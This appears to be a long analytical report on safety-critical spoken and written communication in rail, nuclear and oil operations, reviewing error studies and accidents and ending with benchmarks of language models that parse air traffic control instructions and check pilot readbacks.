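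The word "authorise" poses a more serious problem. Right Track's *Clear and concise comms*, an article in a British rail safety magazine, warns that a signaller who says "authorised" while explaining a movement, before giving permission for it, could lead a driver to pass a red signal. RSSB's suggested script for sending a train past a red signal uses the word this way. The signaller first says "when authorised", describes the movement, and says "I now authorise you" only after the readback. Aviation had the same problem with "takeoff" before the Tenerife collision. Keeping "authorise" for the permission itself would have almost no downside.

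### Errors in recorded calls

Researchers have listened to thousands of railway calls, but their main figures are hard to compare because they counted errors so differently. Gibson (2002), in *Core-data project*, analysed transcripts of routine calls about protecting the line, in which people arrange to keep trains away from track workers. RSSB's *Collecting and analysing railway safety critical communication error data*, a 2006 project known as T365, used voice recordings and incident reports. RSSB releases both reports only to registered users, and its open summaries give no sample sizes, error rates or correction rates.

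Chase, Multer and McInnis (2024) made figures from two other British studies public by summarising them in *An Analysis of Freight Railroad Voice Communications*. In the first, *A taxonomy of human communication errors and application to railway track maintenance* (2005), Gibson, Megaw and colleagues transcribed calls between signallers and trackside workers. In the second, RSSB's *Safety critical communications* (project T014), Jones and Hickey listened to calls between signallers and train drivers. Chase and colleagues also coded calls recorded in 2005 and 2006 from three American freight railroads.

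| Study | Calls | What counted as an error | How common | Corrected during the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | 188 | Communication errors, apparently excluding missing readbacks | 41 errors, or 22 per 100 calls | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| RSSB (T014) | 466 | Non-standard phraseology, such as not saying "out" | 94% of calls | Not public |
| Chase and colleagues | 4,973 | Non-standard phraseology, wrong procedure, wrong or missing information, memory lapses, readback errors | 79% of calls | 5% of errors |

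Chase and colleagues credit the count of 41 errors to a different team, but the number of calls and the correction rate match Gibson's, so the sample is probably the same. In 83% of those 188 calls, the listener did not repeat the whole message. The speakers still corrected 85% of the errors, so they must have caught many of them without a complete readback. About 3 errors per 100 calls went uncorrected. However, as with the ships' recordings, errors that neither speaker noticed are hard to find, so the true correction rate may be lower.

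The American correction rate was much lower, at 5%, but nearly all the American errors were departures from phraseology. A dispatcher made an error by saying "twenty-four" instead of "two four", or by saying "west" without spelling it. A listener who understood "twenty-four" had no reason to correct it. A 5% rate means about 200 corrections for roughly 4,000 errors, and only 316 calls contained a mistake in what people said, left out or remembered. The crews may therefore have caught more than half of those mistakes or almost none.

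Jones and Hickey also interviewed 24 drivers and 26 signallers, who ranked incomplete or ambiguous information second among communication errors. It was not among the three most common errors on the recordings. One possible reason is that a researcher can hear that a speaker has not said "out" but may not know what a signaller should have mentioned.

### Whether breaking the rules goes with other errors

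Chase and colleagues did not examine whether calls with non-standard phraseology contained more errors of other kinds, but this can be worked out from their appendix, which lists every combination of errors by type of territory. In the table below, a content error is any error except a breach of phraseology or procedure. Content errors include wrong or missing information, swapped digits, memory lapses and faulty readbacks. In territory without signals, crews depend on the dispatcher's spoken words for permission to use the track.

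| Territory | Content errors in calls that broke the phraseology rules | Content errors in calls that followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Without signals | 33 of 1,531 (2.2%) | 23 of 424 (5.4%) |
| With signals | 154 of 950 (16.2%) | 17 of 440 (3.9%) |
| Mixed | 77 of 1,358 (5.7%) | 12 of 270 (4.4%) |
| All | 264 of 3,839 (6.9%) | 52 of 1,134 (4.6%) |

Calls that broke the phraseology rules contained somewhat more content errors overall than calls that followed them, but fewer in territory without signals, where speech matters most. Most of the gap in territory with signals comes from omissions. If calls whose only content error was an omission are not counted, the overall rates are 3.8% and 3.7%.

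These numbers are rough. When two people coded the same calls, their agreement scored 0.475 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Omissions are especially hard to hear, and 94% of them came from territory with signals, a figure that may reflect the coding as much as what the crews did. Calls without numbers can't break the rule about numbers and give people less to get wrong, which would make the rule look more useful than it is.

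If an AI system listening for errors had raised an alarm at every breach of phraseology, it would have done so in 77% of the American calls. Of the calls with an alarm, 6.9% had a content error, compared with 6.4% of all the American calls, so the operators would soon have ignored the alarms.

Accident data also suggest that phraseology isn't the main problem. *The role of communication errors in railway incident causation* (Shanahan, Gregory and colleagues, 2007) found that miscommunication played some part in about a third of railway incidents. *Taking a human factors approach to safety critical training* (Gibson, Mills and colleagues, 2019) put the share at 21%, based on 235 British incidents. According to Chase and colleagues, Shanahan's team found no lapses in standard phraseology in its sample. The largest cause of miscommunication was people leaving out information or not communicating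 at all.

Supporters of the rules can answer that saying digits separately is meant to prevent rare confusions, such as "fifteen" and "fifty" on a bad line, and that one such confusion could kill people. A sample from 6 of the 202 dispatchers' territories at three railroads can't rule out such confusions. The case for readbacks is separate. Chase and colleagues cite a fatal accident in India that a missing readback contributed to. The public data don't show whether calls with complete readbacks end with fewer uncorrected errors.

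### Getting staff to follow the rules

Britain has been trying to improve how rail staff talk for almost three decades. *Changing safety critical communications behaviour* (Lowe and Nock, 2007) describes a working group set up in 1997 and changes made in 1999. The chapter's publicly available summary gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

A later investigation suggests that the changes did not last, or never reached enough people. In 2019 Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) examined an incident at Balham in south London. A tamper, a machine that packs stones under the track, moved about 600 metres without authority, ran over a junction and entered a platform. A passenger train had crossed the same junction 75 seconds earlier. The person in charge of the section of track closed for engineering work had given incomplete information about where the tamper was.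 According to Right Track, RAIB found that because of poor communication throughout, nobody clearly understood where the tamper was or what to do.

RSSB's rules address this kind of failure by requiring the caller to begin with an exact location and whoever leads the call to check that both parties understand the actions. But RAIB found that in the 20 years before the incident, such communication had "not been embedded as standard practice in the rail industry". It blamed training and monitoring, and found that some signallers were too embarrassed to use formal methods such as the phonetic alphabet.

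Right Track also reports that some drivers avoid making emergency calls by radio, partly from embarrassment and partly because they worry about stopping the job. RSSB concedes in its training resource *RED 69 Make that call* that formal speech can feel "even silly" at first. Australian railways are promoting the same habits, and RailSafe's *Safety Critical Communication* offers a video on the phonetic alphabet and a newsletter, first issued in April 2026, on clear and consistent communication. An operator might feel silly saying "Foxtrot two five" to an AI system, particularly if the system plainly understood ordinary speech.

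### Clear words and a wrong picture

On 10 April 2016 a tractor driver at Hockham Road level crossing, near Thetford in Norfolk, telephoned a signaller in Cambridge for permission to cross. The signaller asked what he was driving and how long he needed. The driver answered that he had a tractor and needed one minute. The signaller said there was a train in the area, asked again, got the same answer and gave permission. The call lasted 27 seconds and ended when the train was 64 seconds away. The train hit the tractor at 84 mph and seriously injured the driver.

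RAIB's *Collision between a train and tractor at Hockham Road user worked crossing* (2017) lists the signaller's permission to cross as a cause of the accident, but not unclear wording. The signaller thought the train was three to six minutes away. He looked at his display but overlooked the train, and he did not notice when its displayed position changed twice during the last 15 seconds of the call. He had slept for about 11.5 hours between the start of his Friday night shift and the accident on Sunday. He disliked the computer workstation and had spent only three hours on it that year. Warning lights at the crossing would probably have prevented the collision, but Network Rail, which runs the track, had switched them off because it doubted their reliability.

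As with the frigate's imaginary platform, a readback would not have revealed the false belief. Unlike the parties at Balham, who did not share essential facts, the two men at Hockham Road had exchanged the facts that the Rule Book required. The missing fact was the train's position, which the signaller had on his screen.

The conversation did contain one ambiguity, since "one minute" might or might not have included opening the gates, which RAIB thinks would take about another minute. In RSSB's sample call for level crossings, published later in 2017, the signaller asks whether the driver has allowed time for the gates. The question is sensible, but a signaller who believes a train is at least three minutes away might still allow a crossing that takes two.

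Network Rail's remedies focused on what signallers look at and think about. Network Rail required signallers to use a more detailed display and tested a spoken commentary, in which they talk through each decision as they make it. It also introduced "decision points" and a three-minute rule, according to a *Recommendation Status Report* (2022). A decision point is a place on the line that a signaller uses to judge whether an approaching train is too close.

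Such aids have limits. In RAIB's *Near miss at Forestry user worked crossing, Norfolk, 18 September 2021*, a signaller again decided that people could cross although a train was approaching. He could not remember checking the barriers at another crossing, his usual clue. The check would not have helped, because the train had already passed those barriers.

The spoken commentary is the most promising of these remedies for AI systems, because it reveals the belief behind a decision. If the Cambridge signaller had said, "The train hasn't reached Harling Road," a colleague could have looked at the screen and corrected him. An AI system could also state the fact its advice depends on, and an ordinary program could check that statement against the instruments. This would catch a false belief about a train or a pump, as long as the instruments were right and the system stated the belief it had actually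 used.

### What monitored calls could show

Rail companies have to monitor their staff's calls, but they do it by hand, so they assess only a small share. RSSB's *Using artificial intelligence to improve the monitoring and evaluation of safety-critical communications* describes a prototype that combines speech recognition with language processing to check whether staff follow selected rules. The prototype handles about 30 assessment forms in two hours, and RSSB thinks it could cut that to 30 minutes.

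To find out whether the rules reduce errors, researchers need a record of whether each message was correct, separate from its score for rule-following. They could build one for telephone calls from level crossings, because the railway already logs train movements. A program could compare every permission to cross with the position of the nearest train. This would reveal unsafe permissions that nobody noticed because the caller got across in time, which don't show up in accident reports or transcripts.

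For each call, the researchers would record which rules the speakers followed, whether the readback was complete, whether the permission was safe and, if not, whether anyone corrected it in time. They should compare calls handled by the same signaller under similar workloads. Otherwise, the rules might seem to reduce errors only because careful signallers are more likely to follow them and also make fewer errors.

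The study would need a sample of about 9,000 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that 3.2% of calls that break the phraseology rules end with an uncorrected error, which is roughly Gibson's rate, that following the rules halves that rate, and that only 6% of calls follow them, as in T014. The sample would be nearly twice as large as the one Chase and colleagues coded, but software could do the coding.

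## Process plants and nuclear control rooms: spoken orders, handovers and alarms

Recordings from a nuclear simulator can show whether each spoken report was true, which railway recordings usually can't. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of communication quality on team performance in digital main control*, studied nine crews in a simulator of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor whose operators work mainly from computer screens. Each crew had a shift supervisor, operators for the reactor, turbine and electrical supply, and a technical adviser.

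The crews were practising for a steam generator tube rupture, in which radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the circuit that drives the turbine. The supervisor works through an emergency procedure, asking the operators about the plant and telling them what to do. Kim and colleagues sorted the exchanges into four forms.

| Form | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | The supervisor speaks and nobody replies | 4% |
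| Two-way | An operator replies | 55% |
| Three-way | The supervisor also acknowledges and confirms the reply | 18% |
| Self-confirmed | The supervisor checks a display without asking anyone | 23% |

Three-way communication is the recommended form in an emergency, but the crews used it for fewer than one step in five. They were in a hurry, and the two most common forms were quicker.

The researchers then counted unsafe acts, meaning human errors that could make the plant less safe. They did not count every departure from the procedure, because some departures left the plant safer. One crew, for example, isolated the leaking steam generator at once instead of waiting until the procedure called for it. To compare crews, the researchers divided each crew's unsafe acts by the number of steps it performed.

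### "Are the control rods fully inserted?"

Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them stops the chain reaction. One supervisor asked the reactor operator, "Are the control rods fully inserted?" The operator said "Yes," and the conversation ended, but three rods were still partly out. In that case, the procedure requires the crew to add boric acid, which also absorbs neutrons, to the reactor's cooling water. Because the operator's answer was wrong, the crew did not add any.

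Kim and colleagues class this as a two-way exchange with an unsafe act. They contrast it with a three-way exchange about the start-up rate, which shows whether the reactor's power is rising or falling. The supervisor asked whether the rate was negative, the operator correctly said, "Yes, it is negative," and the supervisor answered, "OK. It is negative."

But a third turn would not necessarily have helped with the control rods. The supervisor had heard the answer correctly so, as at Hockham Road, repeating it would not have exposed the mistake. Somebody had to look at the rod display again, and a different question might have prompted the operator to do so. "How many rods are not fully inserted?" is harder to answer out of habit than a question whose usual answer is yes.

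### What nine crews can show

Crews that used more three-way communication committed fewer unsafe acts per step. Haste could explain this correlation, since a crew that rushes may both skip confirmations and misread displays. As with the signallers, it could also be that careful crews both confirm more and make fewer errors.

Kim and colleagues found no clear link between unsafe acts and experience, and they take this as support for their result. However, every supervisor had at least 20 years' experience, so there was little variation in experience. With nine crews, a correlation also has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

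The researchers also looked at which forms of communication the crews had used when unsafe acts occurred. They left out skipped steps and operating errors that had nothing to do with communication. Three-way exchanges had the smallest share. This is weak evidence by itself, because three-way exchanges were also much rarer than two-way ones and somewhat rarer than self-confirmation. Their share of the unsafe acts, *s*, has to be compared with their 18% share of all exchanges. The rate of unsafe acts in three-way exchanges, relative to the rate in the other forms combined, is

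[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [0.18 / 0.82].

If *s* is 18%, the ratio is 1 and three-way exchanges are no safer than the rest. If *s* is 9%, the ratio is 0.45, so unsafe acts are less than half as common in three-way exchanges. Kim and colleagues write that unsafe acts "hardly occur" with three-way communication, which suggests a share well below 18%. They also warn that self-confirmation had a high share of unsafe acts, but this is evidence against self-confirmation only if the share was above 23%. Even a low ratio could overstate the benefit of three-way communication if crews tended to use it on easier steps.

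Kim and colleagues mention that the crews recovered from most of their unsafe acts, either by repeating steps or by noticing the mistake. But they did not analyse these recoveries, the most important thing to measure for oversight, so we can't tell whether three-way communication helped people catch errors or was only associated with their making fewer.

### Confirming out of habit

In at least one case, a supervisor checked the state of the plant with a three-way exchange and an unsafe act still followed. Kim and colleagues suspect that the confirmation was given out of habit, without an actual check. They count a bare "OK" as confirmation of a command, so the 18% may include many exchanges in which nobody checked anything.

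Habit could be a bigger problem with an AI system that repeats every order in the same form. If the operator listens to only half the readbacks, and nothing else reveals a misreading, the operator can catch at most half of the system's misreadings, however accurately the readbacks expose them. A plant could estimate how often operators listen by occasionally inserting a wrong readback while holding back the command. Operators would have to know that the plant does this, and too many false readbacks would waste their time and make them distrust the true ones.

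Screens have also changed what supervisors ask. Chung, Yoon and Min (2004), in *An Extended Framework for Analysing Team Communication in Advanced Nuclear Power Plant*, recorded crews practising for a loss of cooling water in older and newer Korean control rooms. In an older room, a supervisor who depended on the operators for readings asked, "Is the reactor power decreasing and is the start-up rate minus?" In a newer room, where everyone could see the same information, a supervisor said, "Now I see that the reactor power is decreasing," added that the start-up rate was minus, and asked, "Is it correct?"

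The newer question seems safer because two people can see the data, but it gives away the expected answer, so an operator who trusts the supervisor may agree without looking. The older question produces only one reading, but the operator has to look at the data to give it. An operator and an AI system could have both advantages if each stated its reading before learning the other's. This would take longer, so it would suit a few critical facts, such as the position of the control rods.

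Savchenko, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms*, interviewed five experts who had similar concerns. When operators stand at large panels, the supervisor can see what each one is working on. At separate workstations they interact less, and three-way communication tends to break down. The researchers say colleagues typically notice these lapses immediately. They recommend briefings, having two people agree on an action before one of them takes it, and a "mimic screen" that shows the supervisor which procedure and step each operator is on. A similar screen could show what an AI system is doing without it having to announce every step.

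More talk may not be better in a crisis. *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises* (Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller, 2009) compared average and better-performing crews in a simulated nuclear emergency. According to a summary by Psych Safety, it analysed the first 15 minutes of speech and gestures by 14 crews with 61 licensed operators. The better crews had fewer recurring patterns of interaction, and these were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back and forth.

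This finding is hard to reconcile with a rule that every exchange needs three turns, though the study did not test such a rule. It is also another correlation, and better crews may have needed to say less. Together, the two simulator studies give more support to closing the loop on important orders than to closing it on every message.

### Permits and shift handovers

Communication problems are also common in records of real incidents. Chung and colleagues report that written or spoken communication problems caused 25% of human-error incidents at Japanese nuclear plants. They take the figure from research by Hirotsu and colleagues, whose *Multivariate Analysis of Human Error Incidents Occurring at Nuclear Power Plants* draws on a database of all incidents reported over 31 years. Like the shares for ships and trains, the 25% doesn't measure how often people communicate equally badly without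 an incident.

Two of the best-known accidents in the oil industry involved failures to pass information from one shift to the next. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Normally one ran while the other was on standby. That day, workers had removed the standby pump's pressure relief valve for testing. They had not refitted it when the day shift ended at 18:00, according to SPE's *Process Safety*.

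The platform used permits to work, forms that authorise a particular job and record whether it is finished. Maintenance on the standby pump and work on its valve had separate permits. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* explains that neither permit mentioned the other, and that staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office. When the running pump failed that evening, the control room staff knew about the pump permit but not the valve. They started the standby pump, and condensate leaked from the temporary cover where the valve had been.

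The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* recounts that Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that failings in the shift handover and the permit system had left the operators unaware of the missing valve. The permit system was already structured and written, but people often ignored its rules. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, signatures and gas test results were often missing, and operations staff often suspended a permit at the end of a shift without inspecting the site.

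Even with stricter wording, operators reading either permit would not have learned about the other one. The form needed a space for related jobs, and somebody had to fill it in. An AI system that searched every permit before a pump started might have found the second permit, but only if it had information linking the valve to the pump. Otherwise, it could have missed a permit filed under the valve's number.

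The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). It happened while workers were restarting a tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, citing BP's investigation, reports that the night shift had filled the tower until the level reading at its base was 100% and in alarm. At 9:52 a.m. the day shift started feeding in more liquid, at 20,000 barrels a day.

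Brazier (2007), a process safety specialist who summarised the Chemical Safety Board's findings, writes that the night shift had not recorded which steps of the start-up procedure it had completed. BP did not require operators to communicate at a change of shift. During the start-up, people passed key messages by telephone and radio without writing them down. The control board operator and the outside operator had different interpretations of a message about where to send the liquid.

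The board operator kept the tower's drain valve closed, partly because he believed he had orders not to send liquid from the bottom of the tower to the storage tanks. The Chemical Safety Board found that the tanks were listed as nearly full, according to Reliable Plant. Liquid was entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day, or about 830 an hour. Instruments gave false readings, and alarms meant to warn of overfilling did not work properly.

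A written order naming each valve, with a readback from both operators, would probably have exposed their different interpretations. A handover form listing the completed steps would have helped the day shift. But the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were sleeping about five hours a night, so they might well have filled in a form badly. An AI system that relied on the same faulty level readings could have made the same mistake. To detect the problem, it would have had to compare the liquid flowing in with the liquid flowing out.

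The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the Texas City disaster on safety failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation", so it would be wrong to treat it mainly as a language accident. The two disasters also don't show how much a structured handover reduces errors. A company could measure that by introducing structured handovers on some units before others and comparing how many important facts incoming shifts missed with and without them.

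### Codes that look alike

Machines also send operators messages, in the form of labels, codes and alarms. These are often more restricted than anything people say to each other. A code such as 2LBA10CP801A identifies exactly one measurement, so a computer can't confuse it with another, but a person can easily mistake it for 2LBA10CP801B or 2LBA10CP801C, which are also measurements.

Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, tested six graduate students trained in nuclear plant operation. The students checked readings on simulated displays that deliberately included sources of error, such as similar codes, similar system names and readings scattered across several windows. They made 22 errors in 518 checks (4.25%). Confusion errors, mainly due to similar names or codes, were the largest group, with six in one of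 the paper's tables and seven in another. Students mistook the "Nuclear Island Auxiliary" system for the "Nuclear Island", and display window 0 KBE DW101 for 0 KBE DW001.

These are good examples of how an official vocabulary can create mistakes. The students did not also do the checks with more distinct names, so it is unclear how many mistakes better names would prevent. The sample was small, and one student made three of the confusion errors.

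Xiao and colleagues also classified 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Interface problems contributed to 22 of them. In one, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve display meant closed, when it meant open. In another, a procedure used an outdated name for a piece of equipment, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation. Procedural problems occurred in 19 of the 22 events with interface problems (86%) and in 27 of the other 37 (73%). The odds are 2.35 times as high, but the likelihood is only 1.18 times as high. The difference could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), as the researchers acknowledge in their analysis.

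Designers can make codes harder to confuse by adding a check digit. If the digits of every valve number must add up to a multiple of ten, valve 25 becomes 253 and valve 26 becomes 262. An operator or an AI system that gets one digit wrong will then produce an invalid number, which a gate can reject. The check wouldn't catch swapped digits, since the digits of 523 also add up to ten, or an operator who correctly copies the number of the wrong valve. Adding a descriptive name, such as "Bravo suction", would help operators notice that they have the wrong valve.

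### Short warnings and full sentences

Designers of cockpit displays have long assumed that shorter messages are quicker to understand. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a doctoral thesis that Airbus sponsored on its own controlled language. Jahchan (2019), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Improve Human Comprehension?*, compared the company's coded format with more natural wording. A coded order gives the item, a row of dots and the required state, as in "Engine 1.....on", while the natural version is "Turn on engine 1".

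| Participants | Task | Result for the more natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Judge whether a picture matched a message, under time pressure | Faster, with similar accuracy |
| 29 | The same, with more time | No overall difference, but faster when the picture did not match |
| 140 | Follow orders and other messages on a touchscreen, first without hurry and then urgently | More accurate in both phases; faster when urgent, slower when unhurried |

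The last result is the most relevant to operators. The natural messages were longer, but people understood them faster when they had little time. Jahchan attributes this to full sentences having fewer possible interpretations, so the reader spends less time working out what they mean. With no time pressure, the extra reading made people slower, but they still made fewer errors.

Participants understood the coded format better as a statement than as an order. "Speed.....250KT" could mean that the speed is 250 knots or that the pilot should set it to 250 knots. A message marker might remove this ambiguity. Adding a verb within the coded format did not seem to be enough, because participants were no faster or more accurate with messages such as "Oxygen Masks.....Deploy" than with "Deploy Oxygen Masks".

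Overall, 55% of participants preferred the natural messages and 23% the coded ones. People who already knew the Airbus format tended to prefer it, although they too did better with natural wording. A plant that asks its operators which wording they like may therefore choose the less effective one.

Most participants were not Airbus pilots, and they did laboratory tasks instead of flying. The unhurried phase of the touchscreen experiment always came first, so practice may have contributed to the change between phases. The comparison between formats is more reliable because participants saw both formats in each phase.

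Earlier tests on spoken warnings had similar results. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) describes a 1976 NASA study by Carol Simpson, in which pilots heard warnings in a synthetic voice. They responded about a second sooner to full sentences than to two-word messages, even counting the extra time the sentences took to play. But some sentences also added information. "The fuel pressure is low" is clearer than "fuel low" partly because it mentions pressure.

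Jahchan and colleagues also review five trials from the 1990s of Simplified English, the earlier version of Simplified Technical English. Two found that it improved comprehension overall, but the benefit was limited to certain documents, mainly the harder ones. The other three found no significant improvement, even though two of them tested only non-native speakers, whom the language is supposed to help most. None of the trials found that it saved time.

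Zhang's result in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Standard Aviation Phraseology Design* favours controlled language. Forty French-speaking pilots listened to controllers' messages, some in standard phraseology and some with departures from it based on real radio traffic. They pressed a key once they understood each message, answered it or read it back, and then carried it out in a flight simulator game. Non-standard messages significantly slowed their reactions and led to several different interpretations.

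The reported p-value is 0.04973, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and Zhang's abstract doesn't give the size of the delay. The pilots were also trained in the standard phrases, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. The result still gives controllers a practical reason to use those phrases, but it is weaker evidence that a new phraseology would work better than plain language.

Jahchan's and Zhang's findings are compatible. Standard radio phrases keep a verb that tells the pilot what the controller is ordering or permitting, whereas many Airbus messages leave that verb out. Jahchan's natural wording is itself a controlled language, with fixed terms and sentence forms. The evidence therefore favours restricted messages that read like ordinary sentences over those that drop words. Neither researcher compared restricted messages with open dialogue.

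### How large the benefit could be

These studies put an upper limit on how much restricted wording could plausibly help, but they don't give a good estimate of how much it does. If communication problems cause 25% of human-error incidents, perfect communication could prevent at most that share. Restricted wording would prevent fewer, because it can't fix a message that was never sent. In the nuclear interface experiment, confusion errors made up 27% to 32% of all errors, so more distinct names could have prevented at most that share.

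Suppose, generously, that controlled language reduced an AI system's wrong interpretations by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5 per 1,000 orders. If operators caught 70% of these errors, the number they missed would fall from 3 to 2.25. But if the uniform messages led operators to confirm out of habit, and they caught only 60%, the number missed would return to 3.

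## Whether AI systems understand the phrases they repeat

The error rates in that example are invented. The best place to look for real ones is air traffic control, where speech is already restricted and researchers have large collections of recordings. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on controllers' instructions. Even the best model recovered all the important information from fewer than half of the instructions.

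### Finding the parts of an instruction

The researchers took 500 instructions from American and European recordings. Five controllers marked what each instruction told the pilot to do, such as change altitude, and the details the action depended on, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and any condition for carrying it out. Each model had to produce the same breakdown from a written transcript, so none of its errors could come from mishearing.

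F1, the usual measure for such a task, combines the share of the model's parts that are right with the share of the right parts that the model found. It treats every part as equally important, so a model that misses the altitude can still score well if it gets the less important parts right.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each part. They turned the ratings into weights, including 1 for a callsign, altitude or runway, 0.8 for a heading, 0.5 for an execution condition and 0.4 for a radio frequency. The score for an action is then

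exp [ Σ *wᵢ* ln(*mᵢ* + 0.00001) / Σ *wᵢ* ],

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a part and *mᵢ* is 1 if the model recovered that part and 0 if it didn't. The small number is there because zero has no logarithm. The formula gives a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together instead of adding them, so one missing part pulls the whole score towards zero.

In the instruction "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER", RIVER is a point on the route. For this example, we count only the altitude (weight 1) and the condition (weight 0.5).

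| What the model recovers | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude and condition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altitude only | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Condition only | 0.33 | 0.0005 |

In the second row, the missing condition has a third of the weight, and 0.00001 to the power of one third is about 0.02. A pilot who followed the model's version would climb to the right altitude too early, perhaps into another aircraft, so a score of 0.67 is misleadingly high.

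| Model | Ordinary score (F1) | Geometric score | Instructions with everything recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.541 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.451 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.487 | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.647 | 0.338 | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.343 | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.255 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8% |

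The gap between the two scores does not itself measure danger, because a geometric mean can never be higher than the weighted average of the same parts. GPT-5.4's weighted average was 0.774, and it fell to 0.541 only because the geometric mean is a harsher way of averaging. The geometric score's closer match with controllers' judgments is a better reason to trust it. Controllers rated how well 200 of the models' answers preserved the meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the geometric score and 0.44 with F1.

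Chang and colleagues also report that the scores stay the same when the small number in the formula changes by several orders of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since using 0.001 would raise the second row of the example from 0.02 to 0.10. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the exact scores, and the last column doesn't depend on the small number.

### Losing the execution condition

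The models' main weakness was missing execution conditions, which in a plant means closing the right valve at the wrong time. Across the eight models, 3,330 of 5,864 actions scored below 0.10, and in 50.6% of those the model had missed a condition. When the researchers made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.54 to 0.71.

Some of the apparent weakness comes from strict scoring, because a model got credit only for labelling exactly the same words as the controllers. For example, GPT-5.4 kept the number of the heading in 86 of 93 instructions, but often under the wrong label. "Condition" is also a broad label that covers both air pressure settings and warnings about turbulence. In one published example, the controller lets a pilot descend at "your discretion" and tells him to stop short of another runway "after landing". The answer key joins these two phrases into one condition,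 so a model that separated them, as the meaning requires, would get no credit.

Better prompts also helped. Four of the models found an average of 19% of conditions when the prompt only defined the labels, and 59% when it included worked examples. They may have understood many of the conditions from the start without knowing how the answer key divided them up.

A second test depended less on where phrases begin and end. Chang and colleagues constructed 1,000 pilot readbacks, 700 with errors and 300 that were correct or differed harmlessly from the instruction. The models had to judge whether each readback was correct, what was wrong with it, and whether the risk was "high", "critical" or "extreme". The researchers published results by type of error for three models, and of the seven types, all three were worst at identifying a dropped condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini scored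 0.08, Qwen-Plus 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.38. The weakness on conditions therefore seems real, though smaller than the first test suggests.

### Understating danger

GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same geometric score, but GPT-4o mini understated the risk in 45.9% of the 1,000 readbacks and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%. A model cannot understate the risk of a correct readback, so GPT-4o mini understated the risk in about two-thirds of the 700 that contained errors. A plant that chose between these models by how well they break down orders would have missed this difference.

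However, Qwen-Plus gave the right risk level only 53% of the time, and most of its mistakes were overstatements. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, understated 3.1% of the risks but got 24% of the levels right. A model that rates every risk as extreme would never understate one, but operators would soon learn to ignore it.

The ninefold difference also depended on the prompt. After Chang and colleagues added definitions of the risk levels and some examples, GPT-4o mini understated 4.9% of the risks and Qwen-Plus 2.3%. GPT-4o mini's earlier errors apparently arose because the prompt had not made clear what "critical" meant. Plants that use a model to rank alarms should give it their definitions, as they would give them to a new operator.

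Training helped even more than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,035 marked instructions, with extra weight on the most important parts, and its geometric score rose from 0.109 to 0.686, well above GPT-5.4's score without examples. A plant with its own phraseology could train a model the same way if it had enough marked orders.

Chang and colleagues ran the commercial models in April and May 2026 and did not include GPT-5.4 in the readback test. Companies have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no published results for them on this test. The best current models would probably recover everything in more than 44% of instructions, but how many more is unknown.

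### Systems that check readbacks

A system that listens has an easier task than one that follows instructions, because it can compare two versions of the same message. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for Chinese air traffic control. A small classifier first predicts whether a reply is a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or not a readback. The system then retrieves similar exchanges as examples. Finally, a language model, Qwen3-14B, identifies the purpose and key values of both messages, compares them, and confirms or changes the prediction.

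SCOPE correctly labeled 91.05% of 1,140 exchanges. The exchanges came from real traffic, but the researchers made the incorrect readbacks by altering correct ones. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising accuracy from the classifier's 72% to 91%.

Two methods that compared the messages by fixed rules got only about 26% right. Labelling every exchange "correct" would have scored 48%, so these rules were badly suited to choosing among five labels. The result is not evidence against a gate that compares an order and a readback in the same fixed form, since such a gate only has to check whether they match.

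Without the examples and the classifier's guess, the language model's accuracy was only 47.98%, the same as if it had called all 1,140 readbacks correct. Its F1 score also matches, so it seems to have approved every readback. A listening system that did this would never raise an alarm, and operators might take its silence to mean that all was well.

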